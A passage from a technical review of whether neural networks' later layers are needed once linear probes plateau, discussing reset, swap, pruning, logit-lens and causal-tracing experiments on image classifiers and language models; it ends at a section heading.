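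For the swap, they trained a VGG-19 on five of the CIFAR-10 classes, saved a checkpoint, trained it further on the other five and saved a second checkpoint. Each task had its own head. They then combined the extractor from one checkpoint with the tunnel from the other.

| Extractor saved after | Tunnel saved after | Accuracy on first task | Accuracy on second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task | First task | 92.04% | 56.80% |
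| First task | Second task | 92.50% | 58.04% |
| Second task | Second task | 50.84% | 93.94% |
| Second task | First task | 50.66% | 93.72% |

Swapping the tunnel changed accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points, while swapping the extractor changed it by 36 to 42. Masarczyk and colleagues conclude that the tunnel compresses activations in a way that doesn't depend on the task.

The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The second tunnel started from the first one's weights, and tunnel weights change little during training, so the two tunnels may have been nearly the same. Using tunnels from two networks with different random starts would be a harder test, because one network's tunnel might not use the directions in which the other's extractor represents features.

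The result also depended on the number of classes. When the tasks had seven and three classes, the tunnel trained on seven worked for both tasks, but the tunnel trained on three did badly on the seven-class task. A tunnel therefore does not pass on the extractor's features unchanged. After training on the second five-class task, a new head fitted directly to the extractor got 74.4 per cent on the first task, while a new head fitted to the tunnel's output got only 56.1 per cent.

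Masarczyk and colleagues also trained from scratch versions of VGG-19 with fewer convolutional layers, again on pairs of five-class tasks. These networks did about as well as the original unless they were shorter than its extractor. The start of the plateau may therefore be a fair guide to how deep a network needs to be for a task like this.

These results are compatible if the tunnel applies a simple transformation that the old head relies on. The trained network would then need its later layers, even though a shorter network can learn the task without them. Resetting the tunnel replaces the transformation with a random one, so the head receives activations it was never fitted to. Swapping replaces the tunnel with another that applies much the same transformation and arranges its output in much the same way. In a shorter network, the head is trained on whatever the last layer outputs, so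 the transformation may never be needed.

### Resetting one layer or many

The reset experiment follows Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, who seem at first to have found the opposite. They changed one layer of a trained network, left the rest alone and measured accuracy without any further training. In re-initialisation, the layer gets back the exact random weights that it had before training. In re-randomisation, it gets new random weights drawn from the same distribution. They call a layer critical if accuracy collapses and "ambient" if it hardly falls. (The journal version that Zhang and colleagues published in 2022 uses "robust" for the latter, as the rest of this section does.)

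In a network with three hidden layers of 256 units, trained on MNIST, replacing any layer's weights with new random ones reduced accuracy to chance. When layers were instead reset to their original starting weights, only the first layer was critical. Neither set of random weights contains information about digits, so the difference must come from the rest of the network, probably because the other layers trained alongside a layer that began with the original weights and still partly fit them. How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not obviously predict whether it could be reset without much loss of accuracy, so the tunnel's small weight changes are not good evidence that it is dispensable.

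In VGG networks on CIFAR-10, the early layers were critical and the later ones were mostly robust to re-initialisation. ResNets had critical layers throughout, usually in the first block of each stage, where the activations change shape and the skip connection can't copy them unchanged. Many of the other blocks were robust even to new random weights, probably because the skip connection carries most of the signal past them. But in smaller ResNets such as ResNet18, many of these blocks became critical when the network was trained on ImageNet.

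A VGG tolerates the reset of a single later layer, but not of the whole tunnel. Joint resets by Zhang and colleagues suggest why. In a network with five hidden layers, also trained on MNIST, resetting all the layers after the first together did serious damage, although networks like this tolerate resetting such layers one at a time. Resetting every other layer did much less harm, so about half the layers could be reset together. The trained layers in between can apparently compensate for some of the disturbance. The tunnel reset affected about a dozen consecutive layers, with no trained layers in between. More generally, resetting or removing layers one at a time doesn't show whether a network can do without all of them at once.

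Zhang and colleagues then trained ResNets from scratch in which every block except the first in each stage was either frozen at random weights or left out. The table compares their test errors, in per cent, with those of the normally trained network and with the average error after resetting one block other than the first in its stage.

| Network and data | Unaltered | One block reset | Blocks frozen during training | Blocks removed before training |
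|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| ResNet152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

(The last column is the same for both networks because removing the blocks leaves the same small network.) On CIFAR-10, the extra depth raises accuracy by less than one percentage point. On ImageNet, it raises ResNet152's accuracy by almost ten points, even though erasing what any one block has learned lowers it by only 0.7 points on average. Frozen random blocks recover more than half of those ten points, so untrained layers can help too, although ResNet50 was less accurate with them than without them. The contrast between the datasets fits the probe curves, which level off early on CIFAR-10 and late on ImageNet. These networks lacked batch normalisation,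 a standard training aid, and had much higher errors than ResNets trained with it, so the exact differences in accuracy may not carry over.

Liu fixed later layers at weights chosen to point the classes as far apart as possible, instead of at random weights, and trained the rest of the network around them. In the five-layer MLP on Fashion-MNIST, test accuracy fell from 89.6 per cent to 89.4 with the last layer fixed, 89.2 with the last two and 88.5 with the last three. In a three-block vision transformer, fixing every fully connected layer outside the attention mechanism lowered accuracy only from 89.80 to 89.78 per cent. These results show that the fixed layers' weights need little or no training if the other layers can adapt, but not that a network can do without those layers, since they still run.

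### Cutting blocks out of vision transformers

Vision transformers are better suited to the strict test. Most have a residual stream of the same width from the first block to the last, so researchers can remove any block and keep the original head.

Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, chose which blocks to remove by how little each one changes its input. If x is a token's activations before a block and y its activations after, the block's importance is:

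S = 1 − average of (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The average covers all tokens of 512 images. A score near zero means the block barely changes the direction of the activations. Viespoli and Nanni removed the blocks with the lowest scores and tested the network on ImageNet with its original head and no retraining.

The results varied widely between models. DINOv2-Giant, which has 40 blocks, kept 98.4 per cent of its original accuracy after losing ten. ViT-Base, which has 12, lost seven percentage points of accuracy with the first block removed and classified only 3.3 per cent of pictures correctly after losing four. DeiT-Base, which has the same design but a different training recipe, tolerated about twice as many removals.

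The DINOv2 result is the best evidence here that part of a trained network is non-essential, but it does not support inferring that the features are complete at the first layer whose probe matches the full model's accuracy. The removed blocks could come from any depth, and which ones were removed mattered little. In a separate test with new heads on five other datasets, removing eight random blocks lowered DINOv2's accuracy by 1.4 points on average, while removing the eight lowest-scoring blocks raised it by 0.5. Over all the DINOv2 comparisons, the advantage of choosing by score was not statistically significant. Viespoli and Nanni call this redundancy diffuse. If the network can spare almost any eight of its 40 blocks, the redundancy doesn't begin after some layer where the features are complete.

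The damage also does not grow steadily with the amount removed. Each block has an attention part and a fully connected part. Removing only the attention part from ten blocks left DINOv2 with 83.7 per cent of its accuracy, and removing only the fully connected part left it with 89.5 per cent. Both did more harm than removing ten whole blocks. The two parts of a block may partly offset each other, in which case removing one leaves the other's contribution uncorrected.

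Viespoli and Nanni also fitted new heads to the pruned models on 12 other datasets, including pictures of plankton, tree bark and human tissue. ViT-Base averaged 77.3 per cent with four blocks missing, compared with 79.3 per cent intact. The contrast with 3.3 per cent on ImageNet suggests that the old head caused much of the earlier collapse, although the new datasets also have far fewer classes. DINOv3-Large lost more accuracy even with a new head, falling from 84.9 to 77.2 per cent without four of its 24 blocks and to 57.1 per cent without eight. Its developers trained it to imitate a much larger model, which Viespoli and Nanni suspect left it little spare capacity.

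Their ordinary significance test found no difference between the intact DINOv2 and versions with 4, 8 or 12 blocks missing. An equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than two points for the versions missing 4 and 8 blocks, but not for the one missing 12, whose 90 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 1.4. Studies of matching layers can easily confuse failing to find a difference between a probe and a model with showing that they match.

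Some of the gains that Viespoli and Nanni report from pruning arise because they trained the heads only briefly. On one dataset with 192 training images, the head on the intact DINOv2 never converged and gave every image the same label, for an accuracy of 41.7 per cent. With eight fully connected parts removed, the model scored 85.0 per cent.

### Deleting a block or imitating it

In *TOAST*, Cannistraci, Antonelli and colleagues (2024) either removed runs of transformer blocks or replaced them with a linear map fitted on 500 training images, then trained a new linear head. If the removed run includes the last block, the result is essentially a linear probe on an earlier block.

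Removing the last six of ViT-L's 24 blocks lowered its accuracy from 86.3 to 85.3 per cent on CIFAR-100 and from 78.6 to 66.8 per cent on ImageNet. With only the last three removed, it scored slightly above the intact model on CIFAR-100, but its 74.5 per cent on ImageNet still fell just short of the 95 per cent rule. The frozen blocks were the same for both datasets, so whether the last ones look redundant depends on the labels.

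Replacing the last six blocks with a linear map instead of nothing made no real difference on ImageNet (66.9 per cent), since the new head could already do the work of such a map. In the middle of a network, where later blocks have to read the result, the map can make a huge difference. These are two single-block replacements in a 12-block DINOv2 model:

| Data | Intact | Block deleted | Block replaced with a linear map |
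|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, fourth block | 87.5% | 47.5% | 86.1% |
| ImageNet, seventh block | 74.5% | 28.8% | 73.0% |

Replacing these blocks with a linear map restores nearly all of the accuracy. Since a linear map can only mix and rescale what is already there, most of what the blocks contribute to the score seems to be a rearrangement that the later blocks rely on. From the deletions alone, the blocks would appear to compute something vital. These blocks are a real counterpart to the invented network's later layers, which only swapped two activations.

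Cannistraci and colleagues replaced one block at a time with a linear map and found that the most expendable blocks were in different places in different models. DeiT models were harmed most by replacing their earliest blocks and least by replacing their latest. DINOv2 models showed the reverse pattern, and replacing the last block of the small version reduced ImageNet accuracy by 17 per cent. ViT models were harmed least by replacing middle blocks. For a given model, the pattern was similar across datasets.

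Retraining the whole network hides much of the damage caused by replacing blocks. Cannistraci and colleagues replaced four early blocks of the 12-block DINOv2 with one linear map. The model scored 62.3 per cent on CIFAR-100 when they trained only a new head, and 89.5 per cent when they trained all the remaining weights for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). The intact model scored 92.9 per cent after the same full training. As with Guo and colleagues' retrained model, the recovery is evidence of what the remaining layers can learn, not of what they did before.

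### Margins, calibration and attacks

Later layers might still be useful after accuracy has levelled off, for example by making predictions more robust. The clusters in VGG-19's tunnel become tighter and further apart, so it would take more noise in the final activations to change an image's predicted label.

The later layers may magnify the effects of small changes to the picture itself, as well as the gap between classes. Suppose two class centres are 2 units apart at layer k and 10 units apart at the final layer. A slight blur that moves the activations by 0.5 at layer k might move them by 2.5 at the final layer, which is a quarter of the gap at both layers. The later layers help only if they enlarge the gap by a larger factor than the effect of the blur. The tighter clusters suggest that they do this for ordinary variation between pictures of a class, but they may not do it for unusual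 or deliberate changes.

Wider gaps could also affect calibration, which is how well a classifier's confidence agrees with how often it is right. Suppose two classifiers each get 90 per cent of pictures right in a two-class task. One always gives its answer a probability of 0.90 and is well calibrated, while the other always gives 0.99 and is overconfident. Their cross-entropies are 0.33 and 0.47. By pushing the classes further apart, later layers could make a well-calibrated classifier overconfident or correct an underconfident one. Masarczyk and colleagues did not measure calibration, and the accuracies in the pruning experiments can't show whether either effect occurs. Finding out would require comparing the probe's confidence with the network's on the same held-out pictures.

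Two of Viespoli and Nanni's datasets provide a little evidence on shifted data, because their test pictures come from a different source than their training pictures. One has test satellite images of other regions, and the other has test pictures of plankton taken with another instrument. On both, pruned versions of DINOv2 and SwinV2, another vision transformer, beat the intact models in most cases. The removed blocks therefore don't seem to have protected much against these shifts, though small gains are hard to trust because the heads were trained only briefly.

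Zhang and colleagues tested whether randomising part of a ResNet protects it against attacks that alter pixels slightly to cause errors. Each time the network classified a picture, they chose one stage at random and gave one of its blocks random weights. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 91.1 to 89.5 per cent. Under a weak attack that changes the pixels in a single step, accuracy rose from 12.8 to 69.9 per cent. Under a stronger attack that takes many small steps, it rose only from 0.3 to 6.7 per cent.

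Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the randomness, which makes it harder for the attacker to work out which change will succeed, so the gain doesn't show that the trained blocks had made the network fragile. They warn that an attack designed for random classifiers might defeat this defence completely. The altered block could also come from any stage. Testing whether the layers after the first matching layer add robustness would require attacking the full network and the shorter classifier (the earlier layers plus the probe) separately, with changes designed for each.

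## Language models when layers are read early or removed

A probe on a language model tests much less of the later layers' work than a probe on an image classifier does. A CIFAR-10 network sorts images into ten classes, and its probes predict the same ten. A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 in GPT-2 and over 250,000 in BLOOM. Researchers usually probe it for something far narrower, such as whether a film review is favourable. If that probe's accuracy levels off at layer 12, the later layers may still determine whether the next word is "and", "but" or "because".

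Because attention moves information between the tokens' residual streams, the later layers may also contribute to predictions at other tokens, which a probe on one token can't detect. What layer 20 adds at one token may not change the prediction there, but layer 21 may use it when the model processes a token a hundred places later.

Full-model accuracy is also harder to define for a language model, because it has to express the probed label in words, whereas an image classifier outputs the label directly. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, trained probes to predict from a 24-token passage whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes on small groups of neurons sometimes beat the model's own accuracy. But the probes had only two possible outputs and the model had its whole vocabulary, so those neurons could not have replaced the rest of the model.

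### Probe curves for different tasks

In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) probed nine models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on nine yes-or-no tasks. They propose that models acquire simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers. The table gives probe accuracy, in per cent, at six depths of the 32-layer Llama-2-7B.

| Task | First layer | 25% depth | 50% | 67% | 83% | Last layer |
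|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this city in this country? | 48.7 | 93.0 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Is this film review favourable? (IMDb) | 73.0 | 91.4 | 94.1 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 94.4 |
| Is this sentence from a film review favourable? (STSA) | 67.8 | 51.3 | 84.7 | 89.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 |
| Is the coin still heads up after these flips? | 54.5 | 61.5 | 91.5 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 81.5 |
| General questions that need several steps | 58.4 | 65.7 | 74.0 | 72.9 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
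| Is this claim common knowledge? | 74.0 | 73.6 | 75.3 | 74.4 | 73.4 | 74.3 |

Probes reach their best score on the hard questions at a later layer than the one where the city question becomes easy. But the order changes if the tasks are ranked by the first layer whose probe reaches 95 per cent of the last probe's accuracy. On the general questions, probes reach this threshold at 25 per cent depth, because the last probe does so badly. On the single-sentence reviews, they reach it only at 67 per cent depth, although on the longer IMDb reviews, which test the same concept, they reach it at 25 per cent.

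Two of the rows are misleading. Jin and colleagues conclude from the flat last row that models already understand common-knowledge claims in shallow layers. But they also report F1, which is close to zero when a classifier identifies almost none of the positive examples. The first-layer probe's F1 was 0.031, so its 74 per cent accuracy came from predicting "no" almost every time. By 50 per cent depth, F1 had risen to 0.477 while accuracy had barely changed. The drop to 51.3 per cent on the single-sentence reviews is also an artefact. The AUC at that layer was 0.913, up from 0.744 at the first layer. The probe ranked the sentences well, but its cut-off was set so that it classified nearly all of them as favourable.

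On coin flips and the general questions, probe accuracy tended to peak about halfway through the layers and then fall in all nine models. The head has to predict tokens, not the probed label, so training doesn't directly favour keeping the label easy to read in later layers. On the coin question, a probe at the middle layer is ten points more accurate than one at the last layer, but this doesn't show that the model would answer better without its second half.

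The curves can't be compared with full-model accuracy, because Jin and colleagues did not report the probed models' own answers. They asked only a different model, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, to answer the questions, and used its results to rank the tasks by difficulty. It got 50.8 per cent of the coin questions right, which is no better than guessing. If a probed model did that badly, the probe on its first layer would already match its accuracy, and the match would not show where the model represents the coin's state.

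In larger models of the same family, accuracy usually levelled off at a proportionally earlier layer and reached a higher peak. Jin and colleagues call the layer where accuracy levels off the "converging point". Their printed definition is the last layer at which accuracy changes by less than 3 per cent. On a flat curve that would be the final layer, so the early converging points they report presumably come from a different rule.

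When Jin and colleagues added irrelevant text by putting "aaa" or "bbb" at random in front of each prompt, probes on Gemma-2B reached the same accuracy only at later layers. Rounding the model's weights to 8 bits had a similar effect, but rounding them to 16 bits made little difference.

Finer comparisons between tasks are fragile. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens probed four models with 215 prompts from 16 categories. Some categories, such as spatial navigation, became decodable earlier than others across the models, but the exact order depended on how Bouwens scaled the activations before fitting the probes. The order under the default scaling had a rank correlation of only 0.287 with the order from unscaled activations, and 0.101 with the order when every activation vector was scaled to the same length (1 would mean the same order). Bouwens therefore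 compares only early, middle and late layers, and makes no causal claim.

### Reading the model's own prediction early

Instead of probing for a chosen label, one can read an intermediate layer as a prediction of the next token. The logit lens, which Yan applied to addition, does this with the model's own head. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, explain how it relates to the full computation. Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, so the model's final scores are:

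final scores = LN[h_k + the sum of all updates after layer k] W_U

Here LN is a normalisation step and W_U is the matrix of weights in the head. The logit lens sets the later updates to zero:

logit lens = LN[h_k] W_U

The logit lens at layer k gives the same output the model would produce with every layer after k removed and its original output head kept. A logit-lens curve therefore gives the result of the previous section's strict removal test at every layer.

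Many models fail these tests until late in the network. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens produced no sensible predictions before layer 21 on an example passage, even in a version that kept the model's last layer. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read rather than a plausible next token. The logit lens is also systematically biased towards some tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over a large body of text and found that, in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, this average differed from the average final prediction by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differed by 0.0068 bits.

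Belrose and colleagues developed the tuned lens to correct for this. It adds a trained translator between the layer and the head:

tuned lens = LN[A_k h_k + b_k] W_U

Training fits the matrix A_k and the constants b_k separately for each layer, while the model and its head stay frozen. The fit minimises the difference between the tuned lens's probabilities and the model's final ones. Unlike an ordinary probe, the translator is trained on the model's outputs rather than the correct answers, so it has to reproduce the model's mistakes as well.

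The logit lens and the tuned lens can first give the model's final answer at different layers, even if the earlier layer contains everything needed to determine it. The tuned lens's constants b_k matter when later layers add much the same amount to every input. Suppose the score of "cat" minus the score of "dog" is −2 at layer k when the model will finally answer "cat", and −4 when it will finally answer "dog". Later layers add 3 to both differences, making them +1 and −1. At layer k, the logit lens gives "dog" both times, but the tuned lens can learn to add the 3 and give the correct answer in both cases.

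The matrix A_k accounts for features that change direction from layer to layer. In the earlier invented network, where later layers swapped two activations, the logit lens would read the coin toss at layer k, while a translator could learn the swap and read the label. Belrose and colleagues found such a drift, though a gradual one, in Pythia-12B. A translator fitted to one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with little loss, but the loss grew as the layers' patterns of variation became less alike.

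When an answer appears ten layers earlier in the tuned lens than in the logit lens, the layers in between may be converting it into a form the output head can use. The tuned lens's translator may also rely on a feature that correlates with the model's answer in ordinary text but doesn't contribute to it. Belrose and colleagues checked for this by erasing the directions that most influenced the tuned lens, and found that these directions also tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output.

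Tuned-lens predictions generally approached the model's final predictions smoothly, improving at each layer. Examples that took many training steps to learn tended to reach their final class in later layers, which fits Baldock and colleagues' results for image classifiers.

Lad and colleagues also probed for word meaning, such as whether "bank" has the same sense in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers, where the logit lens still spread its probability over many tokens. They infer that the middle layers represent the meaning but that the model does not yet use it for its prediction. That may be right, but some of the spread could come from the logit lens misreading those layers. The probe also tests for a word's sense rather than the next token, so the two measures would probably differ across layers even with a perfect lens.

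### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues also deleted one layer at a time or swapped two neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, without further training. They then compared the most probable next token with the original model's.

When layers away from the two ends of the network were deleted or swapped, the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original top predictions. Swapping adjacent layers did less harm than deleting a layer, so the order of the middle layers seems to matter less than their presence. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model. Swapping the last two layers was about as bad in some models, but GPT-2 models kept most of their predictions.

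Removing a middle layer does little damage, but the damage tends to rise again at the last layers. Under the non-essentiality claim, it should shrink towards the end, because the features would be complete at some layer and the rest would add nothing. Many of the most expendable layers in these models come before the point where probe accuracy typically plateaus.

Lad and colleagues explain the pattern with four stages. Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. The next layers, up to about the middle, build features that represent meaning. After that, "prediction neurons", which raise the scores of particular tokens, become more common, peaking about 85 per cent of the way through. In the final layers, "suppression neurons", which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons. The stages are a hypothesis, and the boundaries between them are gradual.

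In the last stage, after the leading answer is readable, suppression can remove wrong candidates and make a prediction more confident, but it can also make the prediction less confident. In Pythia models, probability sometimes became more spread out across tokens in the final layers, which Lad and colleagues interpret as toning down overconfident predictions. The most probable token could stay the same throughout, in which case neither top-choice accuracy nor a probe's accuracy would change.

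Removing even the most robust middle layers changes some of a model's top choices. If ten deletions each preserved 95 per cent of those choices independently, only about 60 per cent would survive all ten (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Real deletions aren't independent, so the combined loss could be smaller or larger. When Zhang and colleagues reset several layers of an MNIST network together, the loss was much larger than independence would predict.

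### Cutting out the deepest layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed runs of consecutive layers from seven models with 32 to 80 layers. They chose the run whose input and output pointed in the most similar directions, which was usually deep in the network but before the final layer. They tested each pruned model before and after "healing", a short round of fine-tuning on ordinary web text.

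As layers were removed, accuracy on MMLU, a set of four-choice questions about school, university and professional subjects, stayed roughly level and then fell sharply to chance. The drop came after removing 45 to 55 per cent of the layers in Llama-2 models, about 35 per cent in Mistral-7B, 25 per cent in Phi-2 and 20 per cent in the Qwen models. Healing preserved somewhat more of the accuracy and delayed the drop slightly. A third or more of a Llama-2 model's layers can therefore be removed with little effect on its accuracy on this kind of question.

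The same models got steadily worse at predicting the next token in web text as they lost layers, even after healing. Removing any layers also lowered Llama-2-70B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. MMLU only requires the model to rank the correct one of four letters highest, so a flat score hid these losses, much as a flat probe curve can.

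Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers store knowledge and deeper ones do more complicated computation, such as reasoning. MMLU scores were just as robust when the model had to write out its reasoning first, which counts against another explanation they considered, that small errors build up over a long answer.

A simpler version of the experiment is closer to the usual inference from a probe. Gromov and colleagues removed the deepest layers of Llama-2-70B, working backwards from the second-to-last layer and always keeping the final one. Without healing, MMLU accuracy fell rapidly towards chance and next-token loss rose sharply, even with few layers removed. After healing, this method did nearly as well as using similarity to choose which consecutive layers to remove.

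They take this as strong evidence that healing repairs the mismatch at the join rather than teaching the model new knowledge. That seems likely, because the fine-tuning was short and used general text. But the claim that the deep layers are not essential depends on the result without healing, which is poor. The trained network relied on its deepest layers, although a slightly retrained one could work without many of them. Cannistraci and colleagues found a similar gap when they replaced early blocks of a vision transformer.

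The final layer stayed in place in all these experiments. Its output differed so much from its input that Gromov and colleagues advise never removing it.

### Ranking layers by lost accuracy

Choosing which layers to remove by similarity can fail completely, because a layer that barely changes its input can still be essential. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any set of distinct inputs, there is a transformer that classifies them all correctly but gets every one wrong if a particular layer is removed. That layer's effect on the direction of the activations can be made arbitrarily small, and smaller than any other layer's. Later layers amplify this small change, while other layers make large changes that don't affect the answer.

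The proof only shows that such a network is possible, so they also measured real ones. They removed one layer at a time and scored its relevance by the share of above-chance accuracy that the model lost:

relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (full accuracy − chance)

If a model scores 65 per cent on four-choice questions and 45 per cent without some layer, the layer's relevance is 1 − 20/40 = 0.5. A negative value means that the model does better without the layer. (If accuracy falls below chance, the formula counts it as chance.)

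In OLMo, a language model with 32 layers, layer 16 hardly changed the direction of its input, yet removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66 per cent over ten datasets and reduced the model to chance on one of them. Across OLMo, Mistral and Pythia, the similarity between a layer's input and output was at best a moderate guide to the accuracy lost when the layer was removed (the correlations ranged in size from 0.15 to 0.46). Hinostroza and colleagues found that similarity gave layers the wrong rank in 93.8 per cent of cases. Exact agreement is a strict test, and ranking the 28 layers they compared at random would be wrong 96.4 per cent of the time, so the result is less bad than it sounds. However, they count more than half of the cases as substantial errors.

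Which layers mattered also depended on the dataset. Removing OLMo's block 14 reduced accuracy by about 41 per cent on a set of mathematics tasks and by about 1 per cent on a set of programming tasks. Removing Mistral's block 23 raised accuracy by about 25 per cent on the mathematics tasks but lowered it by about 6 per cent on the programming tasks. Therefore, no single layer marks the point after which this model's layers are unnecessary for every task.

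Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the comparison between knowledge and reasoning with Llama-3-8B. They removed the layer whose loss least reduced performance on the task's own training questions, then retested the remaining layers before each further removal. On HellaSwag, the model scored 79 per cent intact and still scored over 75 per cent with 22 per cent of its layers removed. Removing two blocks hardly lowered its GSM8K scores. These results suggest that models do not need every layer for reasoning tasks, and that some of the immediate damage Gromov and colleagues saw may have come from removing the wrong layers. However, the two studies used different models, and GSM8K scores still withstood much less pruning than MMLU scores.

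A pruned model's performance depends heavily on the data used to choose which layers to remove. These are Llama-3-8B's average accuracies over eight benchmarks after removing a quarter of the network, without healing.

| How the layers were chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None removed | 70.0% |
| Least accuracy lost on each benchmark's own training set | 67.5% |
| Least accuracy lost on a mixture of all eight | 65.0% |
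| Least accuracy lost on one set of easy science questions | 63.2% |
| Smallest change in direction, on the same mixture | 60.1% |
| Least accuracy lost on web text | 50.2% |

The second row comes from eight different pruned models, one per benchmark, so it overstates what a single shorter model could do. Removing one layer could also make another more or less relevant, so the relevance measured in an intact model is not a fixed property of the layer.

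Healing the pruned models by fine-tuning them removed most of these differences when a quarter of the layers were gone. Models that had lost random layers then did about as well as models pruned by either method. The choice of layers still mattered when half were gone. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the healed models scored 42.2 when pruned by accuracy, 31.2 when pruned by similarity and 20.5 when pruned at random. A good score after moderate pruning and healing is therefore weak evidence that the particular layers removed were unimportant.

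Accuracy-based relevance, like the first matching layer, can hide changes to individual answers. It is zero for a layer that corrects some answers and makes the same number of others wrong.

Measures of a whole model don't settle which layers can be removed. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* finds no deeper computation on harder problems, which might suggest that models have depth to spare. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) estimates a model's effective depth from what accumulates in its residual stream. Among eight models, those with a lower ratio of effective depth to number of layers could lose more layers before their next-token predictions became much worse. But choosing which layers to remove by this measure produced worse models than removing the layers that changed their input least. A model can thus appear to have spare depth without having an identifiable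 block of spare layers at the end.

### Using probes to decide which layers to compress

An informal experiment posted on an online forum in July 2026 used linear probes to choose which layers of a language model to compress. The author fitted probes to every layer, then quantised the layers that seemed unimportant, storing their weights with fewer bits. A weight stored in 8 bits can take 256 values, while one stored in 2 bits can take only four.

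The main tests used BERT-base and three kinds of label for words in news articles. Probes for parts of speech and for phrases were most accurate at layer 4, and probes for named entities, such as people and places, at layer 5. The author then quantised one layer at a time and measured how much accuracy each probe lost at its best layer. Accuracy fell when the quantised layer was that layer or one just before it. Quantising later layers had no effect, and the author concluded that they could be compressed without losing accuracy.

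That last result follows from the design of the test. Information in BERT passes from earlier layers to later ones, so changing layer 9 cannot affect the activations at layer 4, and a probe at layer 4 must score the same. The result would be the same even if the model's output depended entirely on layer 9.

The next test was more informative about compression. The author stored the layers that the probes had picked out at 8 bits and the others at 2, for an average of 5 bits. On three datasets not used to fit the probes, this kept 99 to 100 per cent of the original accuracy, compared with 16 to 41 per cent when every layer had the same precision and 2 to 41 per cent when the author reversed the two groups. The probes' choice of layers therefore also worked on new text, including tweets. But BERT-base has no output for parts of speech or named entities, so the scores depend on an added readout.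 If that readout is at an early layer, the experiment supports the sufficiency claim for those labels but does not show what the later layers do for BERT's own task of predicting missing words.

In Qwen2.5-3B, which predicts the next token, the three probes did best at layers 4, 8 and 11. The author describes 25 to 32 of the model's 36 layers as "free", again judging by probe accuracy. The relevant test would be how well the model predicts the next token without those layers, and Gromov and colleagues' results suggest that it would do worse.

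The author acknowledges that the study was small, with one family of BERT-like models, one next-token model and a single random seed. All the tasks involved labelling individual tokens, and the author doubts that the method would work for general-knowledge questions, where it is unclear which features the model needs. The method is limited even for labelling, because when the author trained BERT-base to output named entities itself, the best layer for the entity probe moved to the end of the network. The same rule would then have protected the late layers it had previously left unprotected.

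## Whether the model uses the features that the probe reads

Removing a whole layer can show that a network depends on it, but not which of its features the network depends on. To test the localisation claim, researchers have to change particular features inside a layer and see whether the prediction changes. In such experiments, some features that a probe reads easily matter a great deal to the output, and others hardly matter at all. The layer where a probe reads a feature best also may not be the layer where removing that feature harms the prediction most.

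### Three ways to change a feature

The simplest intervention is to ablate units, which are the layer's individual outputs. Researchers set the chosen units to zero, run the rest of the network and compare its final output with the original. This works best for features whose units encode nothing else. But a probe usually reads a feature from a weighted sum of many units, which is a direction in the activations.

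Erasing a linear direction takes three steps:

1. Fit a linear probe. Its weights w give the direction.
2. Subtract from each example's activations h the part that lies along w: h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w
3. Run the later layers on h′ instead of h.

For example, if w = (1, 1) and h = (3, 1), then w·h = 4 and w·w = 2, so step 2 subtracts (2, 2) and leaves h′ = (1, −1). After this step, w·h′ = 0 for every example, so the probe gives them all the same answer. A new probe may still find the feature along another direction, so researchers often repeat the steps until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

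Erasing the probe's direction also removes anything else that lies along it. In the earlier example of cows and camels, this would remove the animal's shape along with the ground, because the two always agree in the training pictures. The network would then fail, even though the probe had relied mostly on the ground.

The third intervention copies activations from one input's run into another's. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe a version called causal tracing, which looks for the place where a language model recalls a fact:

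1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save all its activations. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the initial vectors for "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer, overwrite the activations with those saved in step 1. Let the later layers continue from there.
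4. Calculate how much of the lost probability comes back:

restored share = (p_copied − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

If the copy raises the probability to 0.462, the share is 0.461/0.922, or one half. (In practice, Hase and colleagues copied from five neighbouring layers at once.)

Copying activations helps to locate a feature only if researchers copy part of a layer. If they copied all the activations of layer k, at every token, the later layers would receive the same input as in the first run and give the same output. This would happen at every layer, including the input, because the activations at any one layer determine the prediction.

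### Units that help the probe and units that the network needs

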